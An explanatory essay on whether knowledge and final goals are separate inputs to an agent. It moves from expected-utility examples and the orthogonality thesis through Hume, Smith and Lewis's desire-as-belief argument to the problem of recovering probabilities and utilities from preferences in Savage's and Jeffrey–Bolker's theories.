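# World Knowledge and Final Goals as Separate Inputs in Formal Models of Agents

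## An agent built from two inputs

Formal models of rational agents usually take two separate inputs. One is a world model, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, given what the agent has observed so far and which actions it could take. The other is a measure of success. Decision theorists and economists normally write it as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, normally write it as a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these rewards over time.

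Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, trace the division between an agent's knowledge and its goals at least to David Hume's account of agency in the eighteenth century, and they count decision theory, game theory and much of economics among the fields that rest on it. More recently, some philosophers and AI researchers have used the same division to argue that an agent could know everything and still have any final goal, so that learning more facts would never by itself make it kinder.

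According to *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, an agent's behaviour at any moment depends only on its prior knowledge, the stimuli it receives, its past experience, its goals or preferences, and the actions it is capable of. Knowledge, stimuli and experience inform the world model, and the agent's abilities determine which actions are available. The goals are a separate input, often set by the agent's designer. An agent need not know its own goals. A thermostat, for example, acts to keep a room at a pleasant temperature, but it would be odd to say it knows that it prefers this.

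### The expected-utility formula

Expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty, combines the two inputs into a single score for each action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as follows:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over every outcome o in the set O

Here A is an action, such as taking an umbrella. O is the set of outcomes that might follow, and o is any one of them. P_A(o) is the probability that o occurs, supposing the agent does A, which the world model supplies. U(o) is the utility of o. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. Then it picks the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility treats this last instruction as a separate component of the theory,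 alongside the probabilities and the utilities, because someone could accept both sets of numbers and still reject the rule for combining them.

The formula also gives a way to distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. It assigns utilities to outcomes, which the agent cares about for themselves, and expected utilities to actions, which matter to the agent only for what they lead to.

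A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.7. The walker values being dry at 1 and being wet at 0, and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella subtracts 0.1. The umbrella guarantees staying dry, so carrying it has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Leaving it at home gives a 0.3 chance of staying dry and an expected utility of 0.3, so the walker carries it.

A second walker has the same beliefs about the weather and umbrellas but values being wet at 1 and being dry at 0. Carrying an umbrella is a nuisance and also keeps this walker dry, so carrying it scores −0.1 and leaving it scores 0.7. The walker therefore leaves the umbrella at home. In the final case, the chance of rain falls to 0.05 for both walkers.

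| What the walker values | Chance of rain | Carry | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being dry | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Carries |
| Being wet | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | Leaves |
| Being dry | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Leaves |
| Being wet | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.05 | Leaves |

The walker who likes being dry now acts differently, but it still values dryness at 1 and the nuisance of the umbrella still subtracts 0.1. Only the probability of rain has changed, to 0.05, which is below the 0.1 at which the umbrella stops being worth the trouble. At that probability the two walkers do the same thing for opposite reasons, so an onlooker who saw them only on fine days could not tell them apart.

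The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If carrying the umbrella lowered the first walker's utility by 0.8 instead of 0.1, the walker would still rank dry with free hands first, dry with an umbrella second and wet last. But at a 0.7 chance of rain, carrying the umbrella would score 0.2 and leaving it would score 0.3, so the walker would leave it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which two utility functions rank three outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices at a 0.6 chance of rain. However, multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which action scores highest.

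### Free combination, one-way updating and swappability

People often call the walkers' knowledge and goals "independent". That word covers at least three different properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

Free combination is the claim that any world model can be paired with any utility function in the agent's formula. The two walkers illustrate this, since they combine the same 0.7 with opposite utilities and the arithmetic works for both. AI textbooks draw the two inputs as different shapes. *Sequential Decisions*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes a decision network in which ovals represent uncertain facts, rectangles represent decisions and a diamond represents utility. *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2* (Poole, Mackworth and Menzel, 2013) uses an umbrella example in which the agent can see the forecast but not the weather.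 One can change the numbers in the diamond without changing any oval.

This freedom is limited because both inputs have to refer to the same outcomes. A walker whose world model doesn't include rain cannot assign a utility to being rained on. The agent's design can also limit it. Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis* that AIXI-tl, a computable relative of the idealized agent AIXI, can only care about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Getting it to care about making huge diamonds in the world would take much more than a new utility function.

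One-way updating is the rule that evidence changes the agent's probabilities but not its utility function. Suppose the walkers start at a 0.7 chance of rain and then hear a forecaster predict clear skies. The forecaster is 44 times as likely to predict this on a dry day as on a wet one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, the walkers divide the old odds of rain (7 to 3) by 44. The new odds are 7 to 132, or a probability of about 0.05. The calculation doesn't use utilities, so even the walker who loves rain must reach the same answer.

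In Dietrich and List's terms, the walker's "derived" preference for carrying an umbrella has changed, but the "fundamental" preference for being dry has not. In the standard theory, as they describe it, fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes never change. They consider this a shortcoming because it leaves a person's preferences as a brute fact, and they build a model in which preferences shift as different properties of the options come to the agent's attention. Whatever its merits, their model shows that one-way updating is optional. A modeller could let a walker start with any utility function, which is free combination, and also let a memorable soaking change it.

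Swappability is an engineering property, meaning that someone can replace a built agent's goal and leave the rest as it is. A thermostat has it, because anyone can turn the dial. So does a program that stores the walker's utilities in a table and looks them up. A program with the single line "carry the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.1" makes the same choices as the dryness-loving walker at every chance of rain (ties aside). An economist could describe it perfectly with the same formula and utilities, but the program contains no utilities to replace. To turn it into a rain-lover, someone would have to rewrite the rule itself. That is easy with one line, but with a neural network of many billions of numbers, produced by training instead of written by hand, nobody may know which numbers to rewrite.

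Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes replacing the goal of such a system. With good enough tools for reading a network's internals, he argues, engineers could find the AI's own concept of what they want it to pursue and aim its planning at that concept. He acknowledges that this requires two assumptions, neither of which follows from the expected-utility formula. The network must have formed such a concept, and it must have developed a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to reach any target it is given.

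Researchers can test whether an agent's goal can be swapped for another, and one small test had mixed results. *Searching for Goals*, a project inspired by Wentworth's proposal, looked for goals inside a small reinforcement-learning agent in a toy open-ended environment and tried to make the agent pursue different ones. The project concluded that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which could be at least partly redirected, but found no long-range, goal-directed reasoning. This is weak evidence about larger systems, which may well plan in ways the toy agent did not. But it does show that an agent can behave as if it had a goal without containing a part that an engineer could remove and replace.

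None of these properties shows which combinations of knowledge and goals are likely to be built. Free combination means that the formula allows the rain-loving walker, but we can't infer from this how many rain-lovers there are. To estimate that, we would need to know what designers want, what training rewards and, for animals, what natural selection has favoured. Swappability comes closest to a practical fact, but even if an engineer can install a goal, that is no evidence that anyone will want to.

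### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the wider claim is the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so his first axis covers both the world model and the ability to use it well. He says "more or less" because of some constraints that he regards as weak. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

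The thesis is about which agents are possible. Yudkowsky calls it a claim about the space of possible designs, with no bearing on whether any researcher would want to build a given one. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that engineers who know how to build a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choosing. In the same paper, he also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That may be right, but it needs separate support because it does not follow from the thesis.

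*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers the more cautious claim that making a system very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This is easier to defend than it may seem, because it could be true even if nearly every capable system people built cared about human welfare.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks the formal models give very little support to any of this. The separation of knowledge from values is "assumed a priori in classical decision theory". He grants that it is convenient for the mathematics but argues that it is badly unrealistic for living organisms, whose perception and learning evolved to pick out what matters for their survival. The way decision theorists describe their own subject gives some support to his claim that the separation is assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia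 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the normative theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate, so the theory naturally has room for any desires.

Yudkowsky treats the same formulas as evidence that knowledge does not determine final goals. Researchers can write exact specifications of agents that would pursue any chosen goal, given unlimited computing power, and he observes that all of these specifications leave "a free choice of utility function". A fully specified agent that values only paperclips is a counterexample to the claim that every mind with that much knowledge must come to value the happiness of others.

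The disagreement is over whether these models show that knowledge and goals are independent or assume it. If a formula of this kind describes something that could exist and act, it refutes any claim about what all minds must value. If it is only a convenient way to describe agents, then the independence was assumed when someone chose to write P and U as two separate functions, and finding it in the model proves nothing about minds.

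## Belief and desire in the Humean theory of motivation

The best-known argument that knowledge and goals are separate in real minds, and not only in formulas, comes from Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He therefore rejects the common idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person, and that virtuous people are those in whom reason wins. *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* lists the quoted line among the passages people most often quote in support of the modern Humean view.

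In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume explains that reason judges what is true and false, and that a fact that excites neither desire nor aversion cannot motivate us, whether we know it or not. Someone who learns that the last train leaves at eleven will act on it only if they want something the train affects, such as getting home. According to Wright's *Motivation* (2012), Hume also thought that people mistake their calm passions for reason. A steady concern for one's long-term health may feel like cool judgement, but Hume would still call it a passion.

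Lecture notes from the University of Texas discuss a possible tension between the slogan and Hume's claim that beliefs about coming pain or pleasure unfailingly give rise to passions. One way to reconcile them is to say that the belief produces a new passion only because the person already dislikes pain. The new passion is then a means to an old end, and the belief has not created a final goal.

### Direction of fit

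The modern argument for Hume's view starts from an example in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says milk and the man buys cream, the mistake is in what he did, and he can correct it by going back for milk. If the detective writes "milk" when the man bought cream, the mistake is in the record. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* notes that philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". A belief resembles the detective's record, which should change to match the world. A desire resembles the shopping list, since the person tries to change the world to match it.

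Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses this contrast to argue that every motivating reason, meaning a reason that explains what someone does, includes a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. His reasoning is that having a motivating reason means having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to change to match, which is a desire.

The argument depends on what "fit" means, and Smith later tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how the two states behave. In his 1994 version, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001), a belief that p is roughly a state that tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make p true. For example, a walker who believes it is dry outside,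 and wants it to be, gives up the belief on seeing rain but keeps the desire.

Sobel and Copp offer counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants a team to win, but the desire fades as soon as the team starts losing. Replying that the driver would give up her belief if she accepted the perception as accurate would make the definition of belief circular, because accepting it as accurate means believing that the road is wet.

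These objections weaken Smith's definition more than they weaken the claim that beliefs and desires are different states. We can usually tell a belief from a desire without being able to define either. But a difference between typical cases is not enough for Smith's argument, which requires every state that sets a goal to be a desire and never a belief. His opponents deny this. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in the same journal that year, concluded that Smith had clarified the debate but had not settled its central issue.

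### From belief and desire to probability and utility

Lewis, in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999), reads Hume as claiming that our actions serve "our values according to our credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accordingly represent a rational agent's state of mind as a pair of functions, C for credences and V for values. C serves as the world model and, like the detective's record, changes with evidence.

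V covers both the fundamental and the derived preferences that Dietrich and List distinguish. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) explain that an agent's desire for something unspecific, such as "I take the umbrella", is the average of the agent's desires for the more specific ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Only desires for possibilities with every relevant detail specified correspond to the utility function.

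This translation doesn't prove Hume right. Hájek and Pettit point out that standard decision theory is compatible with his view, but that someone could add a rule requiring particular beliefs to come with particular desires. The formula allows any combination of beliefs and desires, but rationality may still include such a rule.

### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Lewis opens *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) with an apparent counterexample to the Humean theory. A philosophy department must hire either Neiss, your affable old friend, or Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, so a belief seems to have motivated you against your desire. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold", unenthusiastic desire to hire the best candidate, and that cold desires can motivate people too.

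That reply is weak because it can be given for any action. If we call whatever moves someone a desire, it follows trivially that people are moved only by desires. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), could accept that you wanted to hire the best candidate, but he argues that a desire may result from recognizing a reason. Suppose someone learns that a tooth will hurt next month and books a dentist appointment today. He wants to avoid the pain, but perhaps he wants this because he sees that he will have a reason to avoid it. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, makes a similar point about brain research. Even if it shows that a desire comes before every normal action, many anti-Humeans already accept that. The open question is whether a desire must also come before the belief about what one ought to do.

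John McDowell holds that good and bad people differ partly in what they notice. A kind host and an unkind host may both know that a guest is standing alone, but only the kind host sees this as a reason to go over, and McDowell thinks that seeing it this way requires no separate desire. If he is right, two agents could behave differently because one understands the situation better, and it would be wrong to model them as having the same world model and different utility functions. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, argues that a Humean account, which ties virtue closely to desire, fits the experience of moral deliberation better.

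T. M. Scanlon goes further, holding that a belief about reasons can move someone without any additional motivating element. He also holds that desires get their power to motivate from a belief-like part, in which the person takes something to be a reason. McCormack (2023) attributes to Alex Gregory the related view that a desire to do something simply is a belief that one has a reason to do it.

Some philosophers posit a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* calls a "besire". Having both directions of fit need not require the state to both vanish and persist when the world fails to match it, because the two roles can concern different things. My conviction that I ought to help could respond to evidence for or against it and also push me to help. Noticing that I am not yet helping would not remove it. A more serious problem is that people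 sometimes keep such a conviction but lose the motivation, as can happen in depression. This suggests that humans have two states that usually occur together, though it doesn't show that every possible mind must be like that.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Lewis tried to show that belief and desire cannot be linked in this way even in an ideally rational agent. His target, the desire-as-belief thesis, is that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. He writes Å for the proposition that A is good, so the thesis is:

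V(A) = C(Å)

Here V(A) is how much the agent wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C(Å) is its credence that A is good. The thesis has to hold whatever the agent's credences are, and Å has to be the same proposition throughout. Lewis regarded talk of states that are both beliefs and desires ("besires") as equivalent to talk of desires that necessarily accompany beliefs, so he meant his argument to cover besires as well.

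*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) contains the simplest version. Let A be "the town is building a bridge" and Å be "it is good for the town to build the bridge". A resident gives each of the four combinations of truth values for A and Å a probability of 1/4.

| Possibility | At first | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Building it, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Building it, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
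| Not building it, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not building it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first the resident's credence that the bridge is good is 1/2, so by the thesis the resident wants it to degree 1/2. Lewis also assumes that learning A does not change how much the agent wants A. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance. So if the resident learns that the town is building the bridge, the desire for it should stay at 1/2. The thesis still applies after this discovery, so the credence that the bridge is good must stay at 1/2 as well. In general:

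C(Å | A) = C(Å)

The left-hand side is the credence that A is good, given that A is true. The equation holds at first, because the bridge is good in exactly half of the cases where the town builds it.

Now a reliable source tells the resident that the town has not turned down a bad bridge. This is equivalent to "A or Å", so it eliminates the last row, and the other three possibilities rise to 1/3 each. The resident's credence that the bridge is good is now 2/3, but their credence that it is good given that the town is building it is still 1/2, so the equation no longer holds. Under the thesis, the resident would want the bridge to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 on learning that work had begun, which violates Invariance.

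Nothing about the resident's update is irrational, so Lewis concludes that the thesis must be false. It holds only in trivial cases, such as when the agent is already certain about everything relevant. Hájek and Pettit note that the gap can be large and can go in either direction, which also rules out weaker versions that require only that V(A) be close or proportional to C(Å). For example, if the source had instead ruled out the first row, the resident's credence that the bridge is good would be 1/3, but 0 given that the town is building it.

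Lewis's original 1988 proof reached the same conclusion using a kind of update in which evidence shifts probabilities without making anything certain. He later called the proof "needlessly complicated".

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List agree that three claims cannot all be true: that desire for A always matches the belief that A is good, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes evidence about whether A is good. They think anti-Humeans can sensibly give up one of the last two. Once the resident knows that the town has not turned down a bad bridge, learning that work has begun is weak evidence that the bridge is bad, so the resident could reasonably want the bridge less.

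Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance is false anyway in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used. Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost sure to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, and once you are certain, it has no news value. Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a fully specific possibility already includes the facts about what is good, so an agent needs no further opinion about goodness to evaluate it. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this defence requires strange propositions that make claims about their own goodness, and they see no reason why an anti-Humean should accept them. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Campbell (2017) also rejects an essential assumption of the proof, saying that Lewis's own principles disprove that assumption.

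Bradley and List also show how to keep both the thesis and Invariance. They split each possible world into its physical facts and its facts about value, and they make the probabilities of the two parts independent. The agent then learns only physical facts. "The town has not turned down a bad bridge" mixes physical facts with value, so it is not permitted as evidence.

This is consistent, but it means that knowledge of the physical world will not improve the agent's goals. If physical facts are never evidence about value, then no amount of physics, biology or history will change the agent's beliefs about what is good. Its fundamental desires are beliefs, but ordinary evidence does not change them, as one-way updating requires. Bradley and List do not claim that facts and values can always be separated like this. They need only one consistent case to show that Lewis's conclusion was too general.

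Hájek and Pettit drop the requirement that Å be the same proposition throughout. Suppose "the bridge is good" means "I approve of the bridge". The proposition those words express then changes when the resident's attitudes change, and Lewis's proof no longer works because it holds Å fixed. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy, since such a proposition need not have anything to do with objective goodness. If goodness depends on approval, an agent that approves only of paperclips can truthfully call paperclips good, and learning this will not make it kinder.

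However, Hájek and Pettit suggest another version that is harder to dismiss, in which the right action could be the one that produces the most good as far as the agent can tell. Rightness then depends on the agent's beliefs, but goodness does not depend on its tastes. Two agents with the same beliefs would agree about what is right, and they would want the same thing if rational agents want to do what they think is right. The old disagreement returns over whether rational agents do want this.

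The repair in Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) seems to me the most natural, because it also fixes a problem unrelated to Lewis. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate this problem with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. If desire equals the credence that something is good, your desire to save both would have to be nearly 2, but a credence cannot exceed 1.

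Broome proposes instead that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. Expected goodness weights each degree of goodness something might have by the probability of that degree, so saving two people can count for twice as much as saving one. He thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this view, and that it is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

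The resident's case shows why expectation does better. If we calculate the bridge's expected goodness on the supposition that the town builds it, as decision theory does for actions, it is 1/2 at first and stays 1/2 after the source's news and after work begins. The problem came from using the 2/3 figure, which counts a case in which there is no bridge.

So Lewis's result holds against a narrow thesis, which assumes that desire equals credence in a fixed proposition about goodness, that learning A doesn't change the desire for A, and that evidence may mix facts with values. It doesn't show that beliefs about goodness cannot guide a rational agent's desires. Even a successful version of the thesis wouldn't refute Hume. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis is a claim about what rationality requires, and Smith himself allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires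 to go together. An agent could still have the belief without the desire, though it would be irrational.

### Bostrom's three ways to do without Hume

Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with Hume's theory because the theory blocks the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things about what is good, and that those beliefs would give it good motives. If beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, an agent could hold those beliefs without gaining the motives. But Bostrom says his thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory, and he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate.

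One possibility is that the agent has standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. This argument works against an opponent who thinks moral beliefs have limited motivating force. An agent that cares enormously about paperclips and slightly about doing right will still make paperclips, though it may do the right thing when the choice makes no difference to paperclips. The argument does not work against someone like Gregory, who holds that every desire is a belief about reasons, because on that view there are no independent desires to override beliefs.

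Another possibility is a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Bostrom adds that this would support the orthogonality thesis only if people could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. That condition is most of what the thesis claims, so I don't think it gives the thesis much independent support. The possibility is also hard to reconcile with Smith's account of desire, because Smith would probably call any state that keeps pushing a system towards a goal until the goal is met a desire, however strange the system was.

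The most promising route is to argue that high intelligence might not require the motivating beliefs. To predict and plan well, which is all that Bostrom's "intelligence" requires, an agent may need to know that people believe cruelty is wrong, but it can know this without believing it is wrong. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because such a man could still be excellent at planning. He argues that, similarly, there could be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, and a superintelligent agent might lack the faculty needed to understand them.

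This supports a thesis about intelligence, but not the claim that an agent could have any final goal even if it knew everything. If there are moral facts, an agent that knows everything knows them too. Bostrom's planner, which lacks moral understanding, would then be very capable but ignorant of some facts. Whether its goals would stay the same if it learned them depends on whether Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate.

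## Probability and utility as separate quantities in decision theory

In the arguments about Hume, an agent already has numerical degrees of belief and desire. Decision theorists have tried to derive those numbers from the agent's preferences among options, by finding probabilities and utilities that would produce those preferences. Many pairs of probabilities and utilities usually fit the same preferences, unless the theorist adds an assumption that the preferences themselves do not support. Preferences alone therefore usually do not show how much of a person's behaviour comes from belief and how much from desire.

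### Measuring belief and desire from preferences

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a method for measuring a person's utilities and probabilities from their preferences. It begins with an event that can serve as a fair coin. Suppose someone wants a concert ticket, and does not mind whether they get it on heads and nothing on tails or the other way round. Ramsey's followers take this indifference to mean that heads has a probability of 1/2 for that person. Let the ticket have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the person values a book exactly as much as a coin toss between the ticket and nothing, the book has a utility of 1/2. If they value a meal exactly as much as a coin toss between the ticket and the book, the meal has a utility of 3/4. These utilities can then be used to measure the person's other beliefs. If they are indifferent between the meal and a bet that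 pays the ticket if it rains on Saturday and nothing otherwise, their probability of rain is 3/4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), left out belief by studying choices among lotteries with stated probabilities, which the agent accepts. They showed that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function for which the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. One axiom is that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them.

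Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences among "acts", each of which assigns a prize to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, some probability function and some utility function together reproduce them. His theorem seems to fix the probabilities completely, and the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

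These results, called representation theorems, show that an agent with orderly preferences chooses as an expected-utility maximizer would, but not that the agent multiplies anything or that its mind contains two sets of numbers. The one-line umbrella program would pass the tests without containing a utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists now regard a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, rather than as the choice itself. On this view, preferences are part of the mind, but it remains unsettled whether probabilities and utilities are too.

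The numbers also depend on the decision rule. Lyle Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. He then changed the rule so that the agent multiplies belief by utility and subtracts the utility for each outcome before adding up the results. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, every option's score is multiplied by nine and the agent's choices stay the same. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* plots this change of scale beside several others. By itself, the change matters no more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the old and new numbers rank events in the same order of likelihood. Savage's theorem has a more serious problem, because rival sets of numbers can rank events differently even under the ordinary rule.

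### Prizes that are worth more in some states than in others

Savage's probabilities are unique only if a prize has the same utility in every state. Suppose a bookseller and an umbrella seller bet on tomorrow's weather. The bookseller thinks wet and dry weather are equally likely, and money is worth the same to her in both. The umbrella seller gives rain a probability of 0.8, but rain is good for his business, so extra money matters less to him on a wet day. Any sum has 0.625 times as much utility to him as to the bookseller if it rains, and 2.5 times as much if it stays dry. Probability multiplied by utility is then the same for both sellers in each state, so they prefer the same bets even though their probabilities differ.

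The bookseller and the umbrella seller will make exactly the same bets, although the bookseller gives rain a probability of 0.5 and the umbrella seller gives it 0.8. A bet worth 10 to the bookseller if it rains and 2 if it stays dry has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The same prizes are worth 6.25 and 5 to the umbrella seller, and 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 5 is also 6. The expected utilities match for every bet because the umbrella seller values each prize at 0.625 times the bookseller's value if it rains and 2.5 times if it stays dry, and 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5.

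Other probabilities would work as well as 0.8, and *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the general rule. If probabilities p fit the agent's choices, then any other probabilities q that give every state a nonzero chance fit equally well, provided the utilities in each state s are multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Savage's axioms do rule out some ways utility could vary between states. For example, an agent who ranks an umbrella above an ice cream only when it rains would violate them. The umbrella seller does not violate them, since he prefers more money to less in any weather.

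Watching the stallholders learn would not help either. Suppose the forecaster from the first section predicts clear skies, which divides the odds of rain by 44. The bookseller's odds of rain fall from 1:1 to 1:44, and the umbrella seller's from 4:1 to 1:11. Each unit of money is still worth four times as much to the umbrella seller on a dry day as on a rainy one, so the two stallholders continue to make the same bets as each other. Both update their probabilities but not their utilities, as one-way updating requires.

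The economist Edi Karni has made this objection for decades. *Probabilities and Beliefs* (Karni 1996) calls the assumption of constant utility a "tacit convention" that the axioms do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) adds that even if someone has beliefs that obey the laws of probability, their choices cannot show whether Savage's probabilities represent those beliefs.

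Assuming by default that a prize has the same utility in every state gives different probabilities depending on the currency used to describe the prizes. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example that Baccelli adapts. Suppose a franc will be worth one crown if a treaty passes and half a crown if it fails. A trader is indifferent between winning a franc if it passes and winning a franc if it fails. An economist who assumes the franc has constant utility concludes that the treaty has a probability of 1/2. But the trader must also be indifferent between one crown if it passes and half a crown if it fails. If the crown has constant utility instead, and twice as many crowns are twice as good, failure must be twice as likely as success, so the treaty's probability is 1/3.

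Ramsey's use of a coin depends on the same assumption. He requires the event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent doesn't care whether it happens. This is reasonable for a coin toss but much less so for an illness or a flood. Baccelli objects that the assumption removes the difficulty only if one "equates solving a problem with assuming that it is solved".

An observer can infer more about an agent's probabilities and utilities from her choices when she can influence the state. Suppose a homeowner thinks a flood has a probability of 0.5 if she does nothing and 0.25 if she digs a ditch, and she decides whether to dig based on which bet she holds. To describe the same choices with different probabilities and utilities, a theorist must multiply her utilities by one number for floods and another for dry weather, and divide the corresponding probabilities by the same numbers. The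 new probabilities have to add up to 1 both with the ditch and without it. Only multipliers of 1 satisfy both equations, so only the original description fits her choices. This assumes that digging itself doesn't affect her utility and that the value of money in a flood doesn't depend on which bet she took.

The economist Jacques Drèze concluded that theorists could identify beliefs from choices only in such cases. Baccelli disagrees, because the same algebra can also apply to a cautious agent who influences nothing. Such an agent might consider several probability functions and judge each bet by the one under which it does worst, thereby using different probabilities for different bets. Baccelli still thinks choice data cannot solve the problem for an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who has no influence over the weather.

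### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument against desire as belief, allows several probability–utility pairs for a different reason. The agent has preferences among propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and the theory has no separate states, acts and prizes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that even this swim, which Savage used as an example of a prize, involves some chance of cramp, and cramp involves some chance of drowning. The swim's utility is therefore an average over the ways it could turn out. In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's version, every possible proposition divides into more specific ones in this way, so every utility depends on probabilities.

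Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences about acts that tie any prize to any state, including an act that makes a coin toss determine tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory avoids such strange cases by letting the agent keep its actual beliefs about what causes what, but the agent's preferences then give less information about its beliefs.

Broome explains how an agent's preferences can carry information about probability. Take two incompatible propositions, A and B, that the agent finds equally desirable, and a third, C, that is less desirable and incompatible with both. If the agent prefers "B or C" to "A or C", B must be more probable than A, because a more probable B raises the average desirability more. Bolker's impartiality axiom requires that this test of whether A and B are equally probable have the same result for every suitable C. The test applies only to propositions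 that the agent finds equally desirable, so it can't directly compare the probability of something welcome with that of something dreaded.

The remaining freedom takes an exact form. If P and U represent the agent's preferences, so do:

P′(X) = P(X) × (cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

Here a, b, c and d are fixed numbers that must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which keeps the order of preference the same. Second, cU(X) + d must be greater than 0 for every possible proposition X, so that positive probabilities stay positive. Third, cU(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition that is certainly true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The new pair works because P′ × U′ equals P × (aU + b), which adds up across incompatible propositions just as P × U did.

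A job applicant waiting for a letter thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and for her a rejection would be as bad as an offer would be good. The transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 gives the columns on the right.

| News | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Waiting list | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rejection | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
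| Offer or waiting list | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.875 | 0.29 |
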